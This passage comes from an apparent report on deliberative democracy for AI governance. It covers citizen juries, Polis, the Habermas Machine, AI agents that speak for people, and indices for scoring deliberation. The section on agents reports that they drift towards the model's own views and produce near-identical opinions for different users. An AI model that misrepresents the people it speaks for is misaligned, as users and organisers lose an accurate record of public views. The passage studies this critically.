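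The choice of witnesses is a more serious problem. For the health scenarios, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the other two, they heard from recruiters and criminal-justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. Van der Veer and colleagues admit that this may have affected the comparison. Jurors cared more about accuracy in health care, perhaps partly because they had heard from a patient whose life might depend on it. The ICO also noted that jurors may have trusted the systems too much because the presentations stressed their accuracy and said little about their limitations.

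To guard against bias, three independent overseers with no stake in the outcome checked the materials, two opposing experts each made their case, and the researchers who analysed the discussions had not designed or run the juries. The organisers also published the materials, so critics can point out what was missing. These precautions work well against presentations that favour one option, but less well against a question that leaves out an important option, because every speaker then discusses only the options it includes. A better test would be to give similar panels different witnesses or a differently worded question and see whether the answer changes. Organisers can also let members request their own witnesses and reject the options on offer.

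### Does discussion push people to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that groups that already lean one way tend to become more extreme when they talk, for two reasons. First, members mostly hear arguments for that side. Suppose eight members of a group of 12 favour a strict limit on delivery robots and four oppose it. If each contributes one argument, everyone hears twice as many arguments for the limit as against it, even if the two cases are equally good. Second, people compare themselves with the group and adjust their views to fit in.

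Deliberative polls try to prevent both. Moderators bring up any arguments in the balanced briefing materials that nobody has raised. Participants record their opinions in confidential questionnaires instead of voting in front of each other. In America in One Room, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of the 26 most divisive proposals. Their feelings towards each other also warmed by about 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale, while the control group's stayed the same.

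On all 26 proposals, participants who had started at 0 or 10 moved closer to those at the opposite end. Random changes in their answers would also have this effect, because people at the end of a scale can only move towards the middle. But Fishkin and colleagues found that the movement was still significant on all 26 proposals after they compared it with the control group's.

This is good evidence that moderated discussion doesn't drive opposing parties further apart. It is weaker evidence against Sunstein's prediction about the group as a whole, because two parties can come closer together while everyone moves in the direction that most people already favoured. For example, support for letting people stay if they had entered the country illegally as children rose from 65 to 79 per cent. The majority's original view did not always grow stronger, since support on the minimum wage fell from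 54 to 39 per cent, but a proper test would have to compare each small group's final opinions with its own starting point.

Most panels also lack some of the deliberative poll's protections. Their members usually have to agree on recommendations, so they cannot keep their opinions private until the end. The UK jurors voted anonymously, but first they marked on shared charts which advantages and disadvantages they thought most important.

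In Dallas, 97 per cent of participants found the small groups valuable, and more than 90 per cent strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them. Neither figure measures whether a few confident speakers did most of the talking. Researchers would have to measure speaking time or use one of the instruments for scoring discussions to find out.

### Would another panel agree?

Chance alone can make two panels disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of the public would support a rule after learning about it, and members vote independently. A randomly chosen panel of 18 would then have about a 74 per cent chance of a majority for the rule, a 13 per cent chance of a tie and a 13 per cent chance of a majority against. Two such panels would both support the rule only about 54 per cent of the time. A panel of 100 would support it 97 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the public would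 support the rule after learning about it, even a panel of 18 would be very unlikely to fall short of a majority for it.

The Manchester and Coventry juries can be compared directly because they had the same programme, materials and facilitators. Their votes were similar on strokes, kidneys and criminal justice but differed on recruitment, where Manchester's jurors gave each of the three systems six votes and 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose system B. A regulator who had commissioned only one jury would have received a clear recommendation on recruitment from Coventry but not from Manchester.

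If the 36 recruitment votes were divided at random between two groups of 18, a difference this large in support for system B would occur about 2 per cent of the time. With four scenarios, the chance of at least one such difference is about 7 per cent. Chance could therefore explain the difference, but not very convincingly. The juries may have had different kinds of members, or a good argument may have come up in one city but not the other. Such differences are more likely when members influence one another, because one persuasive person can move several votes.

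The agreement on the other three scenarios is encouraging, but it doesn't resolve the objection about steering. Both juries heard the same experts, so a bias in the presentations would have affected them in the same way. Parallel panels with identical programmes test whether the result depends on who is on the panel. Independent teams would have to design the programmes separately to test whether it also depends on the organisers.

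The result of a deliberative poll depends less on how any one discussion goes. The Dallas poll had roughly 40 small groups, so one unusually persuasive person could influence only a small share of the participants. Organisers of a large panel can get some of the same benefit by mixing members into new groups and recording which conclusions several groups reached separately.

### Does a panel that has learned still represent the public?

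The share of participants who supported the bond for newborns fell from 43 per cent before the Dallas weekend to 13 per cent afterwards. When a panel does its job well, its members may come to think less like the people they were drawn to represent.

For Fishkin, the purpose of a panel is to show what people think after they have studied a question, since an ordinary survey already shows what they think before. A panel that gave the same answers as a survey would have been a waste of money, unless the organisers wanted to confirm that people keep their opinions after studying the question.

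Lafont draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. At the start, panel members resemble the public in their opinions as well as their features. By the end, their opinions may no longer match the public's, and the panel would then lose much of its claim to speak for everyone else. People who never took part have to live with a result that nobody has persuaded them to accept. She would therefore use panels only to inform and challenge public debate.

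Her objection is stronger for some changes of mind than for others. Suppose panel members lower a speed limit for delivery robots because they learn that the robots take twice as long to stop on wet pavements. Anyone can check that fact, and most people who accept it would probably want a lower limit too. But if members lower the limit because they have spent three weekends with a wheelchair user and now care more about pavement access, outsiders cannot know whether they would have reacted the same way.

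Fishkin replies that organisers can publish the reasons that persuaded the members. This works best for the first kind of change, but his own evidence makes it less convincing for the second. If people who only read the briefing materials in earlier deliberative polls barely changed their opinions, people who only read a panel's report may not change theirs either. They could check the panel's thinking, but many would probably still disagree with it.

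## Can software give a large crowd some of a panel's depth?

Panel members hear arguments that most of the public never will. Several research groups have tried to narrow this gap with software that lets many people respond to one another's ideas without meeting. The simplest tools only sort opinions, while newer ones use language models to draft a joint statement or to represent people who don't take part.

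### Polis and the search for shared statements

Polis is an open-source website where participants write short statements about a question and vote on each other's. They can agree, disagree or pass, but they cannot reply. Taiwan's government has used it for questions about regulating Uber and Airbnb, and an AI company has used it to collect principles for a language model.

The votes form a matrix. In the invented example below, eight participants vote on three statements about delivery robots. A plus means agree, a minus means disagree, and the gap means that participant E never saw the statement.

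| Statement | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban robots from pavements | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − |
| Let robots travel at cycling speed | − | − | − | − | | + | + | + |
| Robots must stop within a metre of a person | + | + | + | − | − | + | + | − |

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes how Polis analyzes such a matrix. Polis first estimates the missing votes, then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to draw a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together. It then divides the people on the map into groups. Here A to E would form one group and F to H the other, because the two groups vote in opposite ways on the first two statements.

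Polis then looks for statements that every group supports. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, estimates the probability that a member of a group will agree with a statement as:

(number who agreed + 1) ÷ (number who voted + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half before anyone has voted. Multiplying the estimates for all the groups gives the statement's score.

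| Statement | Agreement overall | Estimate for A–E | Estimate for F–H | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban robots from pavements | 5 of 8 | 6/7 | 1/5 | 0.17 |
| Let robots travel at cycling speed | 3 of 7 | 1/6 | 4/5 | 0.13 |
| Robots must stop within a metre of a person | 5 of 8 | 4/7 | 3/5 | 0.34 |

The ban and the one-metre rule each have five supporters, but the one-metre rule scores twice as high because its supporters come from both groups.

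The result depends on technical choices that participants never see. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), an analysis of 119 Polis conversations, points out that the software always divides participants into two to five groups. It does this even when they agree about nearly everything, so two groups on the map do not prove that opinion is divided. The software also decides which statements each person sees. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain that it favours statements that are new, help to place people on the map or build consensus.

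Polis can handle very large crowds, but it doesn't attract them. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how vTaiwan, a Taiwanese participation project, used it in December 2024 to prepare a workshop on AI regulation. Only 104 people voted. Polis sorted them into five groups averaging about 21 people, and 44 self-selected participants came to the workshop. The score cannot correct for self-selection, because it treats the views of whoever turns up as the whole range of opinion.

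McKinney and Chwalisz of DemocracyNext argue in *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation* (2025) that Polis on its own maps opinions but is not deliberation. They are right, because participants see what others think but never have to answer an objection. The map is more useful when given to a panel, which can ask why D, E and H rejected the one-metre rule.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a tool that writes new statements instead of selecting from existing ones. They named it after Habermas and published their tests in the journal *Science* in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works with a group of up to five people:

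1. Each person writes a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule known as the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs, combines the predicted rankings.
4. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
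5. The models use the criticisms to produce revised drafts, and the participants rank those too.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The predicted vote in step 3 mattered most for producing statements that people endorsed. The prediction model was small and old, but it beat a leading general-purpose model because the researchers had trained it on participants' actual rankings.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes the participants as a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents, which is only partly correct. Tessler and colleagues say they trained the machine with 2,110 people from a crowd-sourcing website. Over-65s were underrepresented in that group, but a later representative sample gave similar results.

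According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. This lead is modest, since 50 per cent would be a tie, but the machine took seconds while the mediators took minutes. Participants liked the revised statements better than the first ones, and groups were less divided afterwards.

The evidence on minority opinions is mixed. Tessler and colleagues found that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minority opinions more than their share. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* notes that support tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones.

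*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects to the voting rule, the Schulze method. Suppose three members of a group of five slightly prefer draft X to draft Y, while the other two find X unacceptable. X wins by three to two, although Y is closer to common ground. The rule doesn't guarantee that minorities will do well in the next group, even if they did well in the experiments. The paper proposes rules that would let a minority block the statements it dislikes most.

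Participants also never speak to one another, and the machine gives them no evidence. If all five wrongly believe that a delivery robot can stop instantly, the machine will write a polished statement based on that mistake. Landemore, who considered such tools before the *Science* paper appeared, argues that a detailed picture of what people already think can be a starting point for deliberation but cannot replace it, because it contains no exchange of reasons. Tessler and colleagues accept that the machine does not account for the quality of information, and suggest that another AI system could brief participants or check facts.

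### From five people to a thousand

The Habermas Machine has only handled very small groups, in which a human mediator can do nearly as well. Tessler and colleagues expect that with a thousand people, a search for maximum agreement might produce short, bland statements. It would also be hard to check whether the machine's summaries included opinions that nobody had expressed.

Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers. A thousand people would form 100 tables of ten, and the software would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements ten at a time, and combine the ten results into one. People could check their own table's statement and follow what happened to it. When Tessler and colleagues proposed this, nobody had yet shown that it works.

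Layers could also remove a minority view early. Suppose 300 of the thousand people object to a rule, three at each table. If every table leaves the objection out of its statement, the next round won't include it, even though 30 per cent of the participants share it. Organisers could prevent this by passing up each table's main disagreement along with its agreement.

### A short list in place of one statement

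Fish, Gölz and colleagues developed generative social choice, in which a language model turns people's written opinions into a short list of statements instead of a single one. The list represents the participants proportionally. It can include wording that no participant wrote, because the model predicts how people would judge statements they have not seen.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) explains a guarantee of this kind, called "justified representation". With n participants and k places on the list, there are n/k people per place. A list satisfies justified representation if, whenever at least n/k people all approve of the same statement, at least one of them approves of something on the list. With 1,000 people and five places, the threshold is 200 people.

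This requirement is weak, because a list can satisfy it while 199 of those 200 people find nothing they approve of. Two very popular statements might also satisfy it alone, leaving the other three places open to any statement. Generative social choice therefore uses a stricter version, which also assigns every participant to one statement, with about the same number of people for each.

Hafid and colleagues compared several selection rules on real American discussions about protests, with between 105 and 307 participants per question. On the two most controversial questions, rules based on justified representation left the fewest people without a statement they approved of when the list had only two or three places. Picking the most popular statements did no better than picking at random, because popular statements often have the same supporters. Picking statements with support across political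 groups worked better than popularity but usually not as well as the representation rules. These results support the selection rules, but the researchers used statements that participants had written, so they didn't test whether a language model can write good statements or predict people's reactions to them.

Proportional lists partly answer the objection that automated summaries lose minority views. Enríquez and colleagues cite several studies in which language models underrepresented such views. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might put them under "community impact" or omit them. A proportional list with five places would not have to include them either, because its guarantee would only cover groups of at least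 2,000 people. The list would need 50 places to give a group of 200 any guarantee.

The objection is therefore strong when organisers are looking for rare hazards. They can keep every original comment searchable and, as Weinberg suggests, show participants how the software classified their comments so that participants can report mistakes. A proportional list works well for finding the main positions in a debate, but those positions may contradict each other, and somebody still has to choose between them.

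### Agents that speak for people

All these tools require people to read and write, which limits how many questions each person can consider. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this limit at Google DeepMind in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An AI agent interviews a person and then represents them in a discussion with other people's agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and another AI model, the Policy Writer, keeps revising a draft policy.

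The researchers started with simulated people, whose life stories a language model had written. In 1,000 discussions, their agents drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. Some of the ideas were interesting, such as whistleblower protection for an agent that reports another's misconduct. But the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Statements like "humans must approve high-stakes actions" are a poor test of disagreement, because people can all accept them while having very different actions in mind.

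Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to a task in which nobody could get everything. The agents had to divide a budget between four priorities, for example four ways to protect privacy. The researchers measured a person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the four differences)

If someone wants to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

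In 5,947 of these simulated discussions, the researchers randomly varied how the agents behaved. People had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Stating exact figures also helped, though exaggerated figures helped less than honest ones. Agents had more influence if they spoke later, or if they ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the four other models. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference. With so many discussions, even small effects become statistically significant, so the results are better evidence of the effects' direction than of their practical importance.

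Anyone who learns that stubborn, wordy agents do better has a reason to use one. If everybody does, nobody gains an advantage and the discussion gets worse. Organisers could run all agents on the same model, cap message length and shuffle the speaking order. It is harder to control how stubborn an agent is, because some people have good reason not to compromise. A wheelchair user, for example, should not have to give up access to the pavement to seem cooperative.

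### What 746 people thought of their agents

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans through an online research platform, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each person tried three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety.

| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI model, which wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |
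| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview to an agent, which then spoke for them | 6.9 |
| Direct discussion | Joined the discussion themselves | 7.6 |

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. The agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire after each process, in which direct discussion scored 0.38 standard deviations above the single AI and the agents scored 0.26 above it. The agents closed less of the gap on other measures of satisfaction in the same experiment, about 58 per cent when participants compared the three processes at the end and about 40 per cent in ratings they gave along the way.

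The name "direct discussion" is also misleading if it suggests a panel. Each participant talked to four AI agents with invented life stories and met no other people. Participants split evenly on whether they would rather have an agent or a discussion with other humans, but none of them had tried the human discussion. The experiment supports using agents in place of a single AI model that summarises interviews, but it didn't measure how close agents come to a panel.

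### Do agents express their users' opinions or the model's?

Most of the 746 participants thought their agent had represented them accurately. Habermolt, a public website, gives less reassuring evidence. Each agent on the site interviews its user and keeps a written profile (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*). It can then join discussions without asking the user, write an opinion on the user's behalf, propose group statements and rank those of other agents. The Schulze method picks the winning statement, as in the Habermas Machine. By late May 2026, the site had hosted 140 discussions and 159 agents.

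Agents that wrote from the stored profile produced opinions that were more alike than those from agents that had just interviewed their user about the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 for the first group and 0.649 for the second, on a scale where 1 means two texts are practically the same. Only 33 opinions came from interviews about the topic, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But in one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", which 36 different people are very unlikely to have chosen. Longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive.

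Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's usual views during a debate. This supports the objection that models distort people's opinions in this way. Interviewing people again on every topic seems to help, but it takes up the time the agents were supposed to save.

Users could correct their agents, but of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own system, only 8 ever revised an opinion. The rest may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. A correction also changes only what the agent writes in future, so mistakes in earlier discussions remain unless the user finds and fixes them.

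Low and colleagues also tested whether the winning statements were specific enough to act on. Two AI judges scored statements from ten discussions on a scale from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The winners averaged 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other, while statements from a single model told to be specific averaged 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that specific statements win less agreement, because naming a deadline or a responsible person gives some agents a reason to object. Their figures only partly support this. One judge found the specific statement closer to the agents' views than a standard summary in 26 per cent of clear cases, but the other found it closer in 87 per cent.

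### People who delegate do not hear the arguments

Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI should help citizens deliberate but not do it for them. People change their minds, learn to understand opponents and justify their own views only if they take part. A person whose AI agent attends in their place may keep the opinion they started with.

In the DeepMind experiment, participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after sending an agent. The gap is small, but neither figure measures learning, because people often answer the same question differently the second time, as the kidney experiments showed, and the researchers did not test participants' factual knowledge.

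Anthis and colleagues see an advantage in agents that can discuss technical or confidential material that their users could not. For example, an agent could read a robot's braking data and work out what its user would want given that data. But the result would be a model's prediction of what the person would think after learning the facts. The only way to check that prediction is to teach some real people the same facts and ask them what they think, as a panel does. Without such a check, developers should not treat the agents' conclusion as informed public consent.

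### One huge discussion or many rotating panels

Both of Landemore's designs for larger-scale deliberation keep people in the discussion. The Russian engineer Cyril Velikanov proposed the first, mass online deliberation, in which thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, would share one online space. Algorithms would group similar proposals to give everyone an overview, and randomly chosen participants would moderate and evaluate contributions. Researchers have tried the evaluation step in a Finnish consultation on off-road traffic, but most of the design remains untested.

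Landemore doubts that it would produce much real deliberation. No participant could read more than a fraction of the contributions, and many might scroll through them and leave the arguing to others. Shy people or members of vulnerable groups might go along with an emerging consensus instead of challenging it. Participants would also be self-selected.

Landemore's alternative is to hold a great many randomly selected panels and keep reshuffling their members. At the extreme, France's 67 million people would form 670,000 panels of 100 and rotate until everybody had met everybody else. Each person would meet at most 99 others per round, so this would take at least 677,000 rounds, or about 13,000 years at one round a week. Landemore agrees that this would be far too slow and repetitive, and suggests that involving 10 to 15 per cent of the population might be enough, though she admits that the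 figure is somewhat arbitrary. Even 10 per cent of France would fill 67,000 panels of 100.

Language models could make this cheaper by facilitating small groups, translating and checking facts. Running many panels would also show which conclusions recur. During France's Great National Debate in 2019, 12 of 18 regional panels independently called for a new form of democratic governance to manage the green transition. This suggests that panels can converge on a broad idea, though a third of them did not, and each drew its members from a different region. Panels would find it much harder to agree on an exact limit on risk.

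Like other open calls, mass online deliberation is better suited to collecting ideas than to judging them. Rotating panels can judge them. For a safety requirement, a few dozen panels would be enough to test whether the answer is stable, and they would take a small fraction of the effort of reaching 10 per cent of the population.

McKinney and Chwalisz think people in this debate focus too much on the number of participants. Organisers can also hold deliberations at a higher level of government, hold more of them, give them more influence over decisions, or improve the quality of the discussion. AI may help with some of these, for instance by spotting a perspective that nobody has raised. McKinney and Chwalisz do not oppose larger processes, but they worry that using AI to enlarge them would weaken the trust that members build over coffee or while walking between venues. A developer would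 give a single panel's members real influence by promising to respond publicly to their recommendations, but it could collect a million opinions through agents and ignore them all.

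## How is the quality of deliberation measured?

McKinney and Chwalisz include better discussion among the improvements organisers can aim for, so organisers need a way to measure it. Some researchers score what people say. Others check whether people's preferences fit their reasons, time how long each person speaks, or ask participants what they thought of the meeting. A meeting can do well on one measure and badly on another.

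### The Discourse Quality Index

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) turned Habermas's ideas about good argument into a scoring scheme, the Discourse Quality Index. Coders divide a transcript into speeches and score only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be done. They code each of these speeches for seven features.

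Suppose a shopkeeper on a panel asks for delivery robots to travel at cycling speed because slow deliveries lose customers. Another member answers, "Robots should keep to walking pace. A slow robot can stop before it hits a blind person who steps out of a doorway. You're right that slow deliveries cost shops money, so let them go faster at night." A coder might score this reply as follows.

| Feature | Possible codes | This remark |
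|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0 = speaker disturbed by an interruption; 1 = normal | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 = no reason; 1 = a reason with no clear link to the demand; 2 = one complete reason; 3 = two or more | 2 |
| Content of justification | 0 = interests of a group; 1 = neutral; 2a = greatest good for the greatest number; 2b = help for the worst-off (several can apply) | 0 and 2b |
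| Respect for the groups that would benefit | 0 = only negative comments; 1 = neutral; 2 = at least one positive comment | 1 |
| Respect for other people's demands | As above | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 = ignored; 1 = mentioned but disparaged; 2 = mentioned neutrally; 3 = valued | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0 = speaker holds their position; 1 = compromise on a different question; 2 = compromise on the question at hand | 2 |

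A second coder could reasonably give the justification a 3, because the cost to shops is arguably a complete reason for the night-time exception.

Steenbergen and colleagues used a five-hour House of Commons debate on women's issues from 1998 to test how often coders disagree. Two of the index's inventors separately coded the 56 speeches that contained a demand, and they agreed on 461 of 504 judgements (91.5 per cent). But a third of the judgements were about features that were the same in every speech. No speaker complained of an interruption, all of them mentioned some group's interests, and none offered a compromise. Agreement on the other judgements was 87 per cent.

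Coders also agree sometimes by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two coders gave 73 per cent of the speeches the same rating for level of justification, and would have agreed on about 30 per cent by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.73 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The highest kappa was 0.84, for respect for other people's demands, and the lowest was 0.56, for respect for counterarguments. These are good results, but both coders had helped to write the coding instructions, and coders who had only read them would probably agree less often.

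The simplest way to get an overall score is to add up the scores for features that tend to rise and fall together. In the Commons debate, these were the level of justification (0 to 3), any appeal to the common good (0 or 1) and respect for groups (0 to 2). The average speech scored 3.98 out of 6. The remark about robots would score 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Respect for other people's demands did not fit into the total because, in the nine speeches where the coders could score every kind of respect, speakers who did well on the other features tended to do badly on this one.

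Bächtiger and Lindell note that researchers have no threshold for what total score counts as high or low quality, so they use a best-practice case as a benchmark for other discussions.

The index also leaves out a lot of what happens in a meeting. Coders ignore jokes, gestures and tone of voice. They do not judge sincerity, because they cannot observe it, so a campaigner who only pretends to value an opponent's argument gets the same score as someone who means it. Coders also do not score questions that contain no demand, such as "How far does the robot travel before it stops on wet ground?", though that may be the most useful thing anyone asks in a panel on AI safety.

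### The Deliberative Reason Index

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) criticises the Discourse Quality Index because a panel could exchange polite, well-argued speeches without anyone taking the arguments into account. It proposes the Deliberative Reason Index instead, although Bächtiger helped to develop both. The new index uses surveys of participants before and after the discussion and ignores the speeches. Each participant sorts 20 to 40 statements about the issue, known as considerations, from "most agree" to "most disagree", and then ranks a handful of policy options. If deliberation has worked, any two participants should agree on the options to a similar degree as they agree on the considerations.

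Suppose three panel members each rank four considerations and three options. Ana and Ben both put danger to blind people first and pavement space second, while Carla puts quick deliveries first and danger to blind people last. Ana's first choice is to ban robots, her second is to let them travel at walking pace, and her last is to let them travel at cycling speed. Ben and Carla rank these options in the opposite order. During the discussion, Ben realises that his preference doesn't fit his concerns, and he moves walking pace to the top and cycling speed to the bottom.

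For each pair, the researchers calculate one correlation between the two people's considerations and another between their preferences. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes the usual chart, in which each pair is a point, with agreement on considerations on the horizontal axis and agreement on preferences on the vertical axis. A perfectly consistent pair lies on the diagonal where the two are equal. The distance from that diagonal is:

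distance = |agreement on considerations − agreement on options| ÷ √2

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options, before | Distance, before | Agreement on options, after | Distance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | −1 | 1.27 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Ana and Carla | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben and Carla | −0.8 | 1 | 1.27 | −0.5 | 0.21 |

The average distance falls from 0.85 to 0.14. Niemeyer and colleagues combine the distances into a score that rises as the distances shrink and is close to 0 when the points look random. A high score doesn't require consensus. Ana and Carla disagree about everything throughout, but they are perfectly consistent because their different priorities explain their different choices.

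### Results from 19 forums

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums, 17 of ordinary citizens and two of stakeholders. The score rose in 16 of the 19, and the rise was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in 11.

| Forum | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Queensland jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| Uppsala, members briefed on rules for discussion | 0.34 | 0.53 |
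| Uppsala, members wrote their own rules and did mindfulness exercises | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Uppsala, control group without discussion | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Australian jury on genome editing | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Genome editing, control group without discussion | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Western Australian stakeholders on a biobank | 0.33 | 0.27 |

In the Queensland case, campaigners on both sides had made misleading claims about the road. Members shared many concerns before they deliberated, but their preferences reflected those shared concerns only afterward.

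The two control groups suggest that people don't become more consistent just by answering the survey twice. Conformity is also an unlikely explanation, because people filled in the survey privately, and copying the majority's preferences without changing their minds about the considerations would normally have lowered the score. The bigger weakness is missing data. The analysis includes only 387 of the 722 participants, and only 41 of the 165 in a forum about a bridge in Fremantle. People who had lost patience with the process may have been less likely to complete both surveys.

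Some forums improved much more than others. Across 16 forums, *How Deliberation Happens* found that improvement was most strongly linked to group building, especially when members worked out their own rules for discussion at the start. Each step up a five-level scale of group building went with a score about 0.08 higher. Group building helped most on complex topics. Forums that met for more days did not score higher.

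On complex topics, forums with direct influence over a decision tended to score lower than forums with none, perhaps because members started to argue tactically. The evidence is weak, since only the most and least influential forums differed significantly. But AI safety would count as complex on the researchers' scale, which is based on a question's technical content, breadth and geographical reach. A developer that promises to adopt a panel's requirements should therefore set aside time for group building, rather than assume that higher stakes will improve members' reasoning.

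Scores can also improve when members drop out. In one of the 19 forums, on climate change, the most sceptical members behaved tactically while decision-makers were present, then left when they saw that they would not get their way. Niemeyer and colleagues report that deliberative reason improved after they had gone. Anyone looking only at the score would see a success, even though the panel had lost a viewpoint it was supposed to represent. Organisers should publish the number of dropouts next to the score.

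Scores are only strictly comparable when the surveys contain the same statements and options, so 0.5 on a survey about robots is not necessarily as good as 0.5 on one about a rainforest road. The choice of statements also limits what the index can detect. If nobody writes a statement about how robots behave on ice, members can ignore ice without lowering their score.

### Speaking time and participants' own ratings

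Speaking time is much easier to measure than the quality of an argument. In an hour-long discussion among 12 people, an equal share is five minutes. If two people speak for 20 minutes each and the other ten for two minutes each, the Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality used earlier for online comments, is 0.5.

Group averages can hide this kind of dominance. Niemeyer and colleagues cite a study of one forum in which men and women spoke about equally, as did people of different races. But men and women could have equal total speaking time even if one man and one woman did most of the talking. Organisers should therefore measure each person's speaking time as well as the group figures.

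Equal speaking time does not guarantee equal influence, and some people have good reason to speak for longer, such as a panel's only wheelchair user. Some theorists also object that measures of deliberation favour formal argument over stories and emotion. Niemeyer and colleagues describe an analysis of Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll, in which the least educated participants scored as the least skilled deliberators. This may reflect weaker reasoning or a less formal way of talking. Other studies they cite found no effect of education.

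Participants' own ratings can reveal what a transcript cannot, such as whether somebody kept quiet for fear of ridicule. But most participants have no other panel to compare theirs with, and they may rate an agreeable discussion higher than one in which somebody challenged them. The high ratings that participants gave their small groups in Dallas show that they valued the experience, but don't measure how well they reasoned. Asking specific questions, such as "Did you hold back an opinion?", and including people who left early would make the ratings more useful.

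In its guidelines for evaluating deliberative processes, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, advises evaluators to examine the discussion, the design of the process and the influence of the recommendations. This catches problems that a score for the discussion alone would miss, such as one-sided witnesses or a government that never replies to the recommendations.

### What changes in a large online forum

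The Discourse Quality Index was designed for debates in which everyone hears the same speeches. Hafid and colleagues point out that nobody can read all the contributions in a large online forum. This makes respect for counterarguments difficult to score, because someone who doesn't mention an opposing argument online may never have seen it, whereas a speaker in a parliament has heard it and ignored it. To tell the difference, coders would need to know which comments appeared on each person's screen.

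The workload is also much larger. The Commons debate required nine judgements for each of 56 speeches. At the same rate, a consultation with 10,000 relevant comments would require 90,000 judgements from each coder. Coders could score a random sample instead, but they would have to sample whole threads, because a reply makes little sense without the comment it answers.

The Deliberative Reason Index is hard to use in a large open forum because participants have to complete a long survey twice, before and after deliberating. The calculation is easy, since a computer can quickly compare the 50 million pairs in a group of 10,000 people. But an open forum has no common session, so it has no obvious "before" and "after", and many people visit only once. Organisers could follow a random sample of participants from their first visit and pay them to answer both surveys.

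An argument index is poorly suited to Polis, where people vote on short statements but can't reply to them. "Robots must stop within a metre of a person" is a demand without a reason, so its level of justification is 0. Its author could add a reason, but nobody could reply with an objection, so the author could not answer one or offer a compromise. A low score would reflect the design of the website rather than the ability of its users. The Deliberative Reason Index could in principle be adapted to Polis, because it doesn't require replies. Votes on statements could serve as ratings of considerations if participants also ranked a few options, although most would have voted on only some of the statements.

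The quality of argument is also hard to compare between online and face-to-face discussions, because a transcript of a meeting leaves out gestures and tone of voice, while a chat log contains almost everything participants could use to communicate. Coders would therefore miss more of the face-to-face discussion unless they also worked from video. The 2015 trial described earlier found more equal participation face to face than online, but that result doesn't measure how well people argued.

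### Scoring by language models

Language models can score far more messages than human coders can. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) used a language model to apply the Discourse Quality Index to online group chats. The researchers replaced the index's code for interruptions with one for engagement. The model identified the messages relevant to the policy under discussion and scored them, repeating the process three times. The researchers report high reliability, based on a comparison with a second model and a human check of 108 messages.

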